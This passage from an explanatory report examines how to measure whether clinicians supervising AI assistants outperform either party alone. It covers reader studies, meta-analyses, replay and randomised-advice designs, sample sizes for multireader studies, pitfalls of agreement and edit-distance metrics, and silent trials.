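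The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the gain from adding GPT-4 was small and could have been zero or negative. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. After adjustment, it scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, with a wide confidence interval of 2 to 30. Going by the medians, physicians using GPT-4 also scored about 16 points lower than GPT-4 alone.

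This comparison favours the AI in some ways. Goh and colleagues refined GPT-4's prompt over several rounds before the test, whereas the physicians had to write their own. Clinicians had also already gathered and summarised the facts in each case, which is a large part of diagnosis. The figure for GPT-4 alone comes from only three runs through the same six cases. As Sánchez points out, the trial didn't measure why the physicians failed to match the model, so explanations such as poor prompting or anchoring on a first impression remain hypotheses.

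*From Tool to Teammate*, the preprint of the trial by Everett and colleagues, cites Goh's result as its motivation. In the Everett trial, physicians who used a version of GPT-4 with built-in instructions for working with them scored 7 to 10 points higher than physicians without AI, but 2 to 5 points lower than the AI alone. This gives some support to the idea that Goh's physicians needed a better way of using the model, although other differences between the trials could explain the improvement.

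Most other trials have measured only the gain over the clinician alone, and their results vary. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), also from Goh's group, tested treatment decisions with 92 physicians and five cases. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, an October 2026 review, GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) but added about two minutes per case. The review suggests that differences in the task, the available information or the scoring could explain why this trial found a clear benefit and the diagnostic trial didn't.

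In radiology, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) found no clear gain from two formats of advice. Physicians who saw a model's standard answer were 5.0 points more accurate than physicians without advice (95% confidence interval −1.8 to 11.8), and those who saw a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate (−4.0 to 9.0). It also reports that the format of the advice had a large effect, so a finding that an AI did or didn't help may apply only to the format tested.

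#### Evidence from many fields

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, most from outside medicine. It expressed results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. People and AI together beat people alone by 0.64, but did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Compared with the better of the two alone, combining them tended to raise performance when people were better than the AI and lower it when the AI was better.

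That analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update on generative AI, *AutoAnalysis*, which covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. *AutoAnalysis* found the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). AI agents searched for the papers, screened them and extracted the data. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check, so some of the underlying numbers may be wrong.

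The loss of 0.35 is also less certain than the size of the database suggests. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, about 9%, came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The method puts the pair at a slight disadvantage, because it compares the pair with whichever member did better in the same experiment, and that better result may be partly due to luck. A pair exactly as good as both of its members would tend to show a small loss. This bias probably doesn't explain the whole loss, but it's a reason to estimate the two gains separately.

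Results also varied greatly between experiments, so the average is weak evidence about how any one clinic would do. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, which might mean that having a clinician redo the AI's whole job is a poor way to combine them. But the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways, so the division may not be the reason they did better.

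#### Both gains in the same clinical cases

In *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, a September 2026 preprint, Khosravi and Huo calculated both gains from the published data of two reader studies. Radiologists read chest X-rays in one study, and clinicians judged possible melanomas in the other. Together, the studies covered six settings and 8,723 reads, where a read is one clinician judging one case. The data include the AI's prediction for each case and clinicians' judgements with and without it.

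Clinicians and the AI both gave probabilities of disease, which Khosravi and Huo scored with the Brier reward, 1 − (*p* − *y*)². Here *p* is the stated probability, and *y* is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. A stated probability of 80% scores 0.96 if the patient has the disease and 0.36 if not.

| Setting | Gain over the clinician alone (standard error) | Gain over the AI alone (standard error) | Reads |
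|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays without patient history (design 2) | +0.0056 (0.0026) | −0.0175 (0.0055) | 1,980 |
| Chest X-rays and patient history (design 2) | +0.0024 (0.0031) | −0.0143 (0.0063) | 1,977 |
| Chest X-rays without patient history (design 3) | +0.0185 (0.0073) | −0.0246 (0.0091) | 875 |
| Chest X-rays and patient history (design 3) | +0.0106 (0.0076) | −0.0157 (0.0073) | 875 |
| Melanoma, AI without explanations | +0.0836 (0.0107) | −0.0206 (0.0108) | 1,508 |
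| Melanoma, AI with explanations | +0.0713 (0.0107) | −0.0328 (0.0108) | 1,508 |

In all six settings, assisted clinicians scored higher than clinicians alone and lower than the AI alone. Their gain over clinicians alone is statistically significant in four settings on a one-sided 95% test. The exceptions are the two chest X-ray settings in which radiologists had the patient's history. Their shortfall against the AI is significant in all six settings on the same test. On the stricter two-sided test, it is significant in five and narrowly misses significance in the melanoma setting without explanations. Khosravi and Huo describe the AI's margins as "far larger than their standard errors", but this seems too strong for margins of roughly 1.9 to 3.2 standard errors.

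The AI's lead over the unaided clinician is the gain over the clinician minus the gain over the AI. In the melanoma study, that lead was about 0.104, and assistance closed about 80% of it, or 68% when the AI gave explanations. In the chest X-ray study, assistance closed only 14% to 43% of a much smaller lead. These shares are rough, but they suggest the radiologists mostly stuck with their own judgement, as the readers of prostate MRI did in the previous section.

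The six settings come from two studies, four of them from the same one, so they are much weaker evidence than six separate studies would be. Some clinicians also judged the same case more than once, so seeing it earlier may have affected their later answers. Neither study took place in live care, where clinicians can examine the patient or order another test.

The Brier reward may also make the AI's lead look more important than it is. If a patient has melanoma and the clinician says 70% while the AI says 90%, the clinician scores 0.91 and the AI 0.99, although both would presumably have ordered a biopsy. Clinicians rarely have to state probabilities, so part of their deficit may come from cautious estimates rather than worse decisions. A hospital would want to see their decisions compared in the same way before drawing conclusions about review.

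A person and an AI working together can outperform either one alone. Khosravi and Huo cite a coding benchmark designed for collaboration, on which people working with an AI agent solved 31.11% of problems, compared with 18.89% for people alone and 0.67% for the agent alone. However, that agent was nearly useless by itself, unlike an accurate medical classifier.

### Replaying live cases with one party absent

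A reader study can test the clinician alone, the AI alone and the two together. A hospital that has adopted the pairing sees only how the two perform together, not what the clinician would have decided without the assistant or how the patient would have fared if nobody had checked the AI. Khosravi and Huo propose selecting past cases at random and having either a clinician who hasn't seen the AI's output or the AI alone work through each one from the start. The hospital then scores the answer.

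Replaying every case would be expensive, so the method fills most of the gaps with predictions and uses the replays to correct them. To estimate the gain over the clinician, the hospital first runs a small pilot in which it observes all three results for each case. From the pilot it builds a predictor, *m*, of how well the clinician alone would do on a case with given features. In later cases, *T* is the result of the supervised workflow, *q* is the probability of replaying the case, *R* is 1 if a replay takes place and 0 if not, and *Y* is the clinician's result in the replay. Each case then gets a score:

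**score = *T* − *m* − (*R*/*q*)(*Y* − *m*)**

The estimated gain is the average score across cases. Each case's score is the actual result minus the prediction, with a correction for the prediction's error if the case was replayed. If the hospital replays one case in five, each correction is multiplied by five because the replayed case also represents four that weren't replayed.

Suppose the supervised workflow is right in 85% of 1,000 cases, and the pilot predicts that the clinician alone would be right in 80%. The uncorrected gain is 5 percentage points. The hospital then replays 200 random cases without the AI, and the clinician is right in 140, or 70%, so the prediction was 10 points too high. Adding those 10 points gives an estimated gain of 15 points, the difference between 85% and 70%. A poor predictor therefore doesn't bias the estimate, although it does make it noisier.

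This works only if the hospital selects the cases to replay at random, with probabilities that it fixes beforehand and records. If staff chose the cases that worried them, the replays would contain too many hard cases and the clinician alone would look worse than she is. Every case also needs some chance of selection, or the replays can't correct the predictions for the kinds of case the hospital left out.

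#### Which cases to replay

The same formula gives the gain over the AI if *Y* and *m* refer to the AI instead. With a limited budget, the hospital has to decide how many replays to run for each comparison. Khosravi and Huo's rule allocates more of the budget to the comparison that is harder to settle, because its results are noisy or its gain is close to zero. Within each comparison, it favours cases with hard-to-predict results and cheap replays. The hospital concludes that the pairing beats both alternatives only if the lower confidence bounds of both gains are above zero.

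In simulations where one gain was much closer to zero than the other, the rule led to the correct conclusion that the pairing was best in 77.1% of runs, compared with 65.1% for Neyman allocation, a standard method that considers only noise and cost. When the two comparisons were about equally hard, the new rule did worse, at 39.1%, compared with 44.4% for Neyman allocation and 43.7% for replaying all cases at the same rate. This is because it allocates some replays based on differences that appeared in the pilot by chance. A hospital with no strong reason to expect one comparison to be harder would do well to use equal rates, which are also much easier to explain.

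Small gains may be undetectable under any rule. Khosravi and Huo also ran a simulation based on the chest X-ray data, with about 656 reads and a true gain over the AI of 0.01. Even when the hospital replayed every case, both bounds were above zero in only 9% of runs.

Replays in medicine also have practical problems. For an assistant that classifies images, the AI-alone replay takes almost no extra work, since the hospital can score the AI's original output. The clinician-alone replay takes a clinician's time. In the chest X-ray study, an unaided read took 176 seconds and an assisted one 117 seconds. Every replay also needs a reference standard, and in live care that may depend on what the clinician and AI decided together. If they found nothing suspicious and the patient went home without a biopsy, evaluators can't easily show that a clinician who would have ordered one was right.

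### Randomising which cases come with advice

Statisticians call this last difficulty the selective labels problem, because decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, propose a design that partly avoids it. The AI produces a recommendation for every case, but the human sees it only in randomly selected cases and always makes the final decision. The design can therefore be used where the law doesn't allow an AI to decide.

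Take a clinician who decides whether to treat a patient or wait. A decision to wait is wrong if the patient then gets worse, and a decision to treat is wrong if the patient would have stayed well untreated. Nobody can observe the second kind of error directly. Suppose that 1,000 patients' clinicians saw the AI's advice, and another 1,000 patients' clinicians didn't:

| Patients | Without advice | With advice |
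|---|---|---|
| Untreated, stayed well | 650 | 680 |
| Untreated, got worse | 50 | 40 |
| Treated | 300 | 280 |

Wrong decisions to wait fell by 10 per 1,000 patients. Because the groups were randomized, about the same number of patients in each would have stayed well without treatment. With advice, clinicians correctly left 30 more of those patients untreated, so they treated 30 fewer unnecessarily. In total, wrong decisions fell by 40 per 1,000, or 4 percentage points, although we don't know how many there were in either group. The change in unnecessary treatments is the change in correct decisions to wait with its sign reversed. One line of the published article has the wrong sign, but the 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues has the correct one.

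The design can't give an exact gain over the AI alone. Suppose that in every 1,000 patients, the clinicians treated 100 whom the AI would have left untreated, and the two agreed about everyone else. The AI alone would have an error rate 10 percentage points lower than the clinicians' if all 100 would have stayed well without treatment, and 10 points higher if all 100 would have got worse. The data can't narrow this range without further assumptions, but the range is already narrow when the clinicians and the AI rarely disagree about whom to treat.

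#### What the design assumes

The design rests on three assumptions. First, after allowing for recorded features of the case, whether the clinician sees the advice must not depend on anything else that affects the result. Second, every kind of case must have some chance of coming with advice and some chance of coming without it. Randomisation guarantees both of these. Third, the advice must affect the patient only through the clinician's decision. This could fail if the clinician tells a patient about the AI's warning and the patient then takes medication more carefully.

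Ben-Michael and colleagues also assume that advice on one case doesn't influence decisions on others. This seems doubtful, because a clinician may learn from an alert in the morning and apply the lesson to a patient in the afternoon whose case has no alert. Such learning would make the two groups more alike and hide some of the assistant's benefit. Randomising by clinician or clinic would reduce this problem, but the groups might then differ because they had different clinicians.

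Another limitation is that the method counts treatment as correct whenever the patient would have got worse without it, even if the treatment doesn't work. A clinician who gives useless treatment to dying patients would therefore look accurate. This matters more in medicine than the paper's own application suggests. Researchers would need stronger assumptions to account for whether treatment helps.

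Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the method on bail decisions, using interim data on 1,891 arrests in a Wisconsin county. Seeing a risk-scoring algorithm's recommendations did not significantly change the judge's error rate. Both the algorithm alone and Llama 3, a language model, would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. The human did better than the AI here, unlike in Khosravi and Huo's clinical data, so a hospital can't assume that either the clinician or the AI will do better in its own setting.

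The advice may also help in some kinds of case and harm in others, which the average gains would not show. Ben-Michael and colleagues show how to learn a rule for when to display the advice. In the bail data, the best rule of the simple kind they considered displayed the recommendation only for people with high risk scores, but it lowered the error rate by just 1 percentage point compared with never displaying the recommendation.

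For a hospital that uses AI to read scans and can establish the true diagnosis independently, replays are the better choice because they measure both gains. For treatment decisions, randomising the advice is usually more realistic, though the hospital learns less about the AI alone. Neither approach suits an assistant like AMIE, which takes the patient's history, because a patient can't give a first interview about the same problem to both AMIE and a physician. The hospital would have to randomise patients between the two before the interview.

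## How many clinicians a study needs

Both gains in the previous section are averages over the clinicians who took part. Suppose five clinicians each judge the same 1,000 cases with and without an AI assistant. The study yields 5,000 comparisons but tests the assistant with only five people. Clinicians differ in how they handle advice, so by adding cases we would learn more about these five but very little about how the assistant would affect other clinicians.

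Statisticians call this a fully crossed study, because every clinician reads every case under both conditions. Each clinician serves as their own comparison, so differences in skill and in the difficulty of cases largely cancel out. In an example from *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018), a fully crossed study needs eight readers, while a study with different readers for each condition needs 20, with about the same number of cases. Several trials in earlier sections, including those by Goh and Qazi, used different physicians for each condition.

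### Where the uncertainty comes from

The average gain in a study depends partly on which clinicians took part, since some benefit more from the assistant than others, partly on which cases they read, and partly on how the two combine. In *Assessing the Reliability of the OMERACT Juvenile Idiopathic Arthritis Magnetic Resonance Scoring*, a study of jaw scans without AI, a reading aid had little effect on the scores overall but changed them for particular combinations of radiologist and patient. Statisticians call this an interaction. When each clinician reads each case only once per condition, the measured interaction also includes the clinician's own inconsistency from one reading to the next.

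For *R* clinicians and *C* cases, these sources add up as follows:

**variance of the average gain = clinician variance/*R* + case variance/*C* + interaction variance/(*RC*)**

In this invented example, the standard deviations are 0.06 between clinicians, 0.30 between cases and 0.50 for the interaction. The last two are large because a single comparison can only be 1 (the AI turned a wrong decision into a right one), −1 (the reverse) or 0. With five clinicians and 1,000 cases, the variance is 0.0036/5 + 0.09/1,000 + 0.25/5,000 = 0.00086. The standard error is the square root of this, or 2.9 percentage points.

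The clinician term makes up 84% of that variance, and adding cases doesn't reduce it. Ten times as many cases would lower the standard error only to 2.7 points, while ten times as many clinicians, which takes the same number of readings, would lower it to 1.3. An analyst who treated the original 5,000 comparisons as independent would get a standard error of 0.8 points, less than a third of the correct figure.

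### These clinicians or clinicians in general

The standard error of 2.9 points applies to a claim about clinicians in general. If the claim covers only the five who took part, the standard error excludes the clinician term and is 1.2 points. A hospital that employs only those five could reasonably use the smaller figure, but a regulator usually can't. Under FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a non-binding guidance document on software that marks possible abnormalities in radiology images, a study should demonstrate that the product is safe and effective when its intended users use it, and most of those users will not have been in the study.

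Many papers analyse their data as if their conclusions covered only the clinicians they tested, but word those conclusions as if they covered clinicians in general. *Docs are ROCs* (2020) observes that when studies average their readers' sensitivity and specificity (the shares of sick and healthy patients they classify correctly), the confidence intervals almost always reflect the number of cases but not the number of readers. A recent example is *FOCUS* (2026), which tested AI on brain and spinal cord tissue taken during surgery. It compares the AI with the average of six readers, using tests that reshuffle the cases but keep the same readers. These tests can support a conclusion only about those six readers on similar cases. Hillis and Schartz complain that authors too often fail to specify which population their conclusions cover.

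A study must be considerably larger if its conclusion is to cover clinicians in general and not only those who took part. Hillis and Schartz work through an example with data from five radiologists who looked for tears in the aorta on two kinds of MRI display. They measure accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a radiologist rates a random patient with a tear as more suspicious than a random patient without one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 and apply the conclusion to radiologists in general, a study needs 213 cases with five radiologists or 134 with eight. With three, even 2,000 cases aren't enough. If the conclusion covers only the five radiologists in the study, 126 cases are enough.

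The number of clinicians required depends heavily on how much their gains differ. In the invented example, with 1,000 cases and a true average gain of 4 points, an 80% chance of a statistically significant result takes roughly:

| Standard deviation of clinicians' gains | Clinicians needed |
|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 5 |
| 3 points | 11 |
| 6 points | 35 |

At 6 points, even unlimited cases would only reduce the number of clinicians needed from 35 to about 20. Hillis and Schartz recommend a minimum of four readers for any claim about readers in general. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore that cites their advice, used 17 readers. Nine of them were residents, because the researchers expected residents to differ most from one another.

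These sample-size calculations are useful only if the clinicians are representative. Fifty volunteers who like AI would give a precise estimate for clinicians like them, but that estimate might not apply to other clinicians.

### What the average hides

When the average gain is 4 points, some clinicians may still do worse with the assistant than without it. If individual gains follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 points, about a quarter of clinicians do worse. A larger study would estimate the average more precisely but wouldn't reduce that share.

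A hospital about to give the assistant to someone who wasn't in the study needs an interval for a new clinician:

**average gain ± 1.96 × √(clinician variance + variance of the average gain)**

| | 5 clinicians, 1,000 cases | 5 clinicians, 10,000 cases | 50 clinicians, 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% interval for the average gain | −1.7 to 9.7 | −1.3 to 9.3 | 1.5 to 6.5 |
| 95% interval for a new clinician's gain | −9.1 to 17.1 | −8.9 to 16.9 | −8.0 to 16.0 |

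A study with 50 clinicians provides convincing evidence that the assistant helps on average, but the hospital still can't predict whether it will help the next clinician. The table also understates the uncertainty in small studies because it treats the variances as known. Researchers with only five clinicians have to estimate the spread from those five, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to about 2.78 and widens the interval for a new clinician to roughly −15 to 23.

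Real data give similarly wide intervals. Huo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, had five clinicians read 82 hip X-rays of young children with and without AI. The AUC rose by 0.011 and 0.012 for the two senior radiologists, and by 0.071 to 0.101 for a junior radiologist and two emergency physicians. The average gain is 0.055. Applying the same method to these five gains gives an interval of about −0.07 to 0.18 for a sixth clinician reading the same X-rays. This interval is crude because the five were clearly a mixed group. Knowing that the sixth was junior would help, but the prediction would then rest on three people. Huo and colleagues tested each reader separately and acknowledge that their method may limit how well the results generalize to other clinicians.

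The best evidence on how much the effect of AI varies between clinicians comes from the study of 140 radiologists by Yu and colleagues. They measured error as the distance, on a scale of 0 to 100, between the radiologist's stated probability of a finding and the reference probability. The effect of AI ranged from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better. Some of that range is due to chance, so they adjusted each radiologist's result towards the average to allow for measurement error. After that, the half who benefited least still did 0.36 points worse with AI on average, and the other half did 0.47 points better. These effects are small compared with the radiologists' typical errors, but an overall average close to zero would have hidden them.

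Chance can make clinicians look more different than they are. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* covers 83,265 screening cases read without AI, but only 11 readers, working in pairs. The pairs recalled between 1.4% and 7.9% of women for more tests. Rates varied most among pairs that had read few cases, one of which had read only 118. The overall recall rate was 4.4%, so chance alone could give a pair with that few cases a rate anywhere from about 1% to 8%.

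Luck also creates a false impression that the weakest clinicians gain most. A radiologist who happens to do badly on the unaided readings will probably do better the second time, with or without help. Yu and colleagues found a strong link between poor unaided skill and large gains when they measured both on the same cases, but no significant link when they measured them on separate cases. Grouping clinicians by seniority, as Huo and colleagues did, avoids this problem because the groups don't depend on the test results.

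A hospital can test the new clinician directly, but this takes many cases. With the invented variances, the standard error of one clinician's measured gain would be 5.8 points after 100 cases, about as large as the differences between clinicians, and 1.8 points after 1,000 cases.

### The two standard methods

Most fully crossed studies that account for variation among both clinicians and cases use the Obuchowski–Rockette method or the Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz method. They can't simply average right and wrong answers, because a measure such as the AUC is calculated from a whole set of cases and has no value for a single case.

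The Obuchowski–Rockette method starts with one score for each clinician in each condition, so five clinicians with and without AI give ten scores. It models each score as an overall average, plus an effect of the condition, an effect of the clinician, an interaction between the two, and an error. The errors are correlated because all the clinicians read the same cases, so an unusually easy set of cases raises all ten scores. The method estimates these correlations, often by recalculating the scores with some cases left out, and uses them to work out how much the average gain could differ in a new sample of clinicians and cases.

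In the Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz method, the analyst leaves out one case at a time, recalculates the clinician's score, and converts the change into a value for that case's contribution (*C* times the full score, minus *C* − 1 times the score without the case, where *C* is the number of cases). An ordinary analysis of variance can then treat clinicians and cases as two random samples. *Effect of Image Enhancement Filters on the Detection of Periapical Radiolucent Lesions*, a dental X-ray study, calculated these values for each of its 56 cases. For fully crossed studies, this method is equivalent to the Obuchowski–Rockette method if both calculate the AUC in the same way and the Obuchowski–Rockette analysis also leaves out one case at a time.

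Either method gives a hospital what it needs to calculate the new clinician's interval. The clinician variance in the formula above is twice the figure the software labels as the variance between test and reader. For example, if that figure is 0.00033, the true gains of the middle 95% of clinicians span about 0.10. Hillis and Schartz note that papers rarely publish this figure.

### Reading order

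In a fully crossed study, each clinician sees every case twice and may do better the second time because they remember the case or have had practice. Researchers usually leave a gap between the two readings, called a washout period, so that clinicians forget the cases. Huo and colleagues left four weeks. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, the gap averaged about six days and was sometimes zero. Researchers also shuffle the cases separately for each clinician and session, so that tiredness doesn't always affect the same cases.

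A washout period does little to remove the effect of practice, since people forget individual scans much faster than they forget how to do the task. If practice adds *b* points to the second session and everyone works unaided first, the measured gain is the true gain plus *b*. If half of the clinicians start with the AI instead, their measured gain is the true gain minus *b*, and the two halves average out to the true gain. This average understates the benefit if people learn more from a session with the AI than from one without it, because the extra learning carries over into the unaided session.

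Because of that carry-over, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) always put the unaided session first in *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*. Four radiologists used the written MRI reports of 200 patients to sort deposits in the neck arteries into six types. They matched the expert classification for 69% of arteries unaided, 85% with a small language model and 90% with a much larger one. Two radiologists used the small model first and two used the large model first, with six weeks in between.

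Wang and colleagues found a statistically non-significant difference of only 0.9 points between the first and second AI-assisted sessions. This is mildly reassuring, but it can't show how much the radiologists learned between the unaided session and the first assisted one. None of them specialised in this area, and the two juniors' unaided answers agreed with the experts' barely better than chance on a scale that gives partial credit for near misses, so they had a lot to learn and probably learned fastest at the start. Practice seems unlikely to account for all of the 16-point gain, though the study can't separate the effect of practice from that of AI assistance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that learning may have inflated the benefit and that fatigue may have reduced it.

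Another option is to give each clinician different cases with and without AI, as Yu and colleagues did for 107 of their radiologists. Clinicians then can't remember a case from the other condition, but the comparison for each clinician is noisier because the cases with AI may be harder or easier than those without it.

### Clustered errors, and when cases matter more

The carotid study has 400 arteries but only 200 patients. Both of a patient's arteries appear in the same report, so one badly worded report can cause two errors. The usual correction is to divide the number of judgements by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*α*, where *m* is the number of judgements in each cluster and *α* is the correlation between them. The result is the equivalent number of independent judgements. With two arteries per patient, the 400 judgements are equivalent to between 200 and 400 independent ones. Wang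 and colleagues allowed for this clustering in their group comparisons, and also ran an analysis that counted a patient as correct only if both sides were correct.

Clusters can be much larger when many readers judge the same few cases. In *Consensus-Level and Cluster-Adjusted Evaluation of a Large Language Model for Diagnostic Extraction*, Bosbach, Montazeri and colleagues (2026) gave ten doctors 23 written reports of bone and soft-tissue scans, and ran ChatGPT ten times on each report. With 20 ratings per report and a correlation of 0.247 between ratings of the same report, the design effect was 1 + 19 × 0.247, or about 5.7, so the 460 ratings were worth only about 81 independent ones. Some reports were hard for everyone, but ratings by the same reader had a correlation of almost exactly zero, which means that hardly any reader was consistently better than the rest.

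Bosbach and colleagues conclude that future studies should add cases rather than readers. This follows from the formula when clinicians barely differ. If the clinician variance in the invented example is set to zero, using ten times as many cases cuts the standard error from 1.2 points to 0.4, while using ten times as many clinicians cuts it only to 1.0.

Their result probably doesn't extend to studies of AI assistance. Eight of the ten doctors were specialists in this kind of imaging, and they chose from six possible diagnoses for textbook cases, which left little room for differences in skill. Half of the ratings came from repeated runs of one model whose answers nearly always matched, which raises the correlation between ratings of the same case. More importantly, the doctors worked without AI. Ten specialists may be equally accurate on their own and still differ in how often they follow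 a wrong suggestion, so a team planning a reader study needs pilot data from clinicians using the assistant.

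## Measuring what the assistant can do without its supervisor

A hospital that already uses an assistant usually logs how often its clinicians accepted, overrode or edited the output, and how many cases went through without their help. These figures are easy to collect, but they don't by themselves show that the assistant needs less supervision, because the finished work can look very different from what the software produced. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. An auditor who read only the signed notes would have missed most of the software's errors.

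### What the common measures confuse

A clinician can accept a proposal because the AI is right, or because the AI is wrong and the clinician misses the error. In terms of the AI error rate *e*, the catch rate *c* and the wrongful override rate *v*:

**agreement rate = (1 − *e*)(1 − *v*) + *e*(1 − *c*)**

This treats every uncaught error as an accepted one, although a clinician may also replace one error with another. For supervisors A and B from the first section, whose assistant errs in 10% of cases, the formula gives:

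- A: 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 90.2%
- B: 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 92.5%

B has the higher agreement rate despite making three times as many final errors, because B's extra missed errors raise agreement by 5 points, while the extra wrongful overrides lower it by only 2.7.

The same agreement rate can also come from very different assistants:

| AI error rate | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate | Agreement rate | Final error rate |
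|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 8.4% | 90.2% | 8.6% |
| 10% | 80% | 2.0% | 90.2% | 3.8% |
| 30% | 30% | 1.1% | 90.2% | 21.8% |

The override rate is 100% minus the agreement rate, so it has the same problem. A high override rate can mean that the assistant is poor or that the clinician is vigilant. In 1,000 cases, clinician A overrides 98 proposals, 80 of them correctly, while clinician B overrides 75, only 30 of them correctly.

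Staff acceptance of a draft is some evidence of its quality. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker to look for errors in 1,570 drafted replies to patients. The 132 drafts that staff used had an average of 0.27 errors, compared with 0.69 in the discarded ones. The used drafts still had about one error for every four messages, and some subtle omissions, such as failure to escalate care, were slightly more common in them. The difference for failure to escalate was 1.1 percentage points, or one or two messages out of 132, so it could easily be chance, but it's what we would expect if staff discard drafts with obvious faults and miss subtler ones.

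How often staff use drafts also depends on more than their accuracy. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the drafts, and changes to the prompt raised the rate from 12% to 20%. The software drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. Counting each unused draft as a rejection would therefore make the assistant look worse than it was.

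#### Editing

Another common measure is edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the draft into the final text. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, researchers often use it for AI-drafted replies. The result depends heavily on who edits the draft. In a pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026), 31 physicians at one health system used the same software to draft notes from recorded visits. The average share of words each physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

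Some of that range reflects differences in patients and specialties, but more editing didn't necessarily mean worse notes. Ear, nose and throat specialists gave a perfect safety score to all 26 notes they rated, yet the median note in their specialty had 34.4% of its words changed, compared with 8.3% in family practice. They were probably changing the style or adding details their specialty expects.

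Conversely, correcting a dangerous error may take only one word. In Taylor's pilot, one draft gave the wrong medication dose and another wrongly said the patient had diabetes. Clinicians can also edit a draft and leave the error in. In Biro and colleagues' experiment with drafted replies, at least 65% of physicians missed each planted error, but Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that at most 45% sent each faulty draft unedited. So for each error, at least one physician in five missed it but edited something else in the message.

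Outside experiments, clinicians also differ in how often they correct AI output. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 British general practitioners who use AI to write notes. Of these, 41% said they correct nearly all of the notes, and 16% said they correct a tenth or fewer.

#### Cases finished without help

The share of cases that an assistant finishes without help depends on when it escalates, so it does not measure independence alone. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. A typical question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence level, and a rule determined which answers to accept and which to pass to a clinician.

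Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. For the supervised workflow to reach a target of 76% accuracy, GPT-5.4 needed human review in 39.2% of cases, leaving 60.8% that it would finish without help. Sonnet 5 needed review in 29.6%, leaving 70.4%, probably because its doubtful answers were easier to pick out.

A vendor can raise this share by having the assistant escalate less often, so it means little without the error rate among the cases the assistant did not escalate. Even with that error rate, two assistants can be compared only if they were given the same mix of cases.

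### The same problem with trainees

Hospitals have long had to judge doctors in training, whose work a senior colleague checks. Olle ten Cate, a Dutch researcher in medical education, introduced the idea of entrustment in 2005. Supervisors decide how much supervision a trainee needs for a particular activity, instead of giving a general grade. The usual scale has five levels:

1. The trainee only observes.
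2. The trainee acts with a supervisor in the room.
3. The trainee acts with a supervisor available nearby.
4. The trainee acts without supervision.
5. The trainee supervises others.

Tying the judgement to one activity also makes sense for AI assistants. An assistant might safely renew blood pressure medication with a clinician reviewing the renewals afterwards, but still need a clinician's review beforehand for everything else.

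However, entrustment ratings come from supervisors, who mostly observe trainees while available to help them. A supervisor who steps in early to fix a mistake never finds out whether the trainee would have corrected it. *Considering the interdependence of clinical performance* (Sebok-Syer et al., 2018) argues that trainees' performance depends on the people they work with, which complicates any assessment that treats it as theirs alone. By using an entrustment scale for an AI assistant, the hospital would therefore be asking a better question, but the ratings would still partly reflect the supervisor's influence.

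The comparison with a trainee also fails in several ways. A trainee usually learns from a correction, but an assistant may repeat the same error until its developer changes the software, and that change may alter its behaviour in every clinic at once. Supervisors can infer much from seeing a trainee handle one problem well, because human skills tend to develop together, but an AI may suggest an excellent list of diagnoses and get a simple date wrong. Supervisors also trust trainees partly because trainees admit what they don't know, and an escalation rule only partly replaces that.

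The assistant is easier to assess than a trainee, whom a hospital can't leave alone with a patient as a test, because the hospital can run the software on thousands of cases without anyone acting on the output.

### Silent trials

A silent trial runs a fixed version of the AI in the setting where the hospital intends to use it, but hides the output from those giving care. *STEP* (2026), which presents software for running such trials in pathology, cites a review that found 75 silent trials in 16 countries. Their methods vary widely, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that no formal guidance exists.

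In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested an AI at a Toronto children's hospital. The AI reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which are obstructed and will need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on held-out images from the original data, but 0.50, no better than chance, on 523 kidneys in the silent trial. At the chosen threshold, the AI labelled every kidney as obstructed.

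The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images raised the AUC to about 0.85. If clinicians had been checking the output, they would presumably have overridden many of the false alarms, so the final decisions might have looked acceptable even though the AI was useless.

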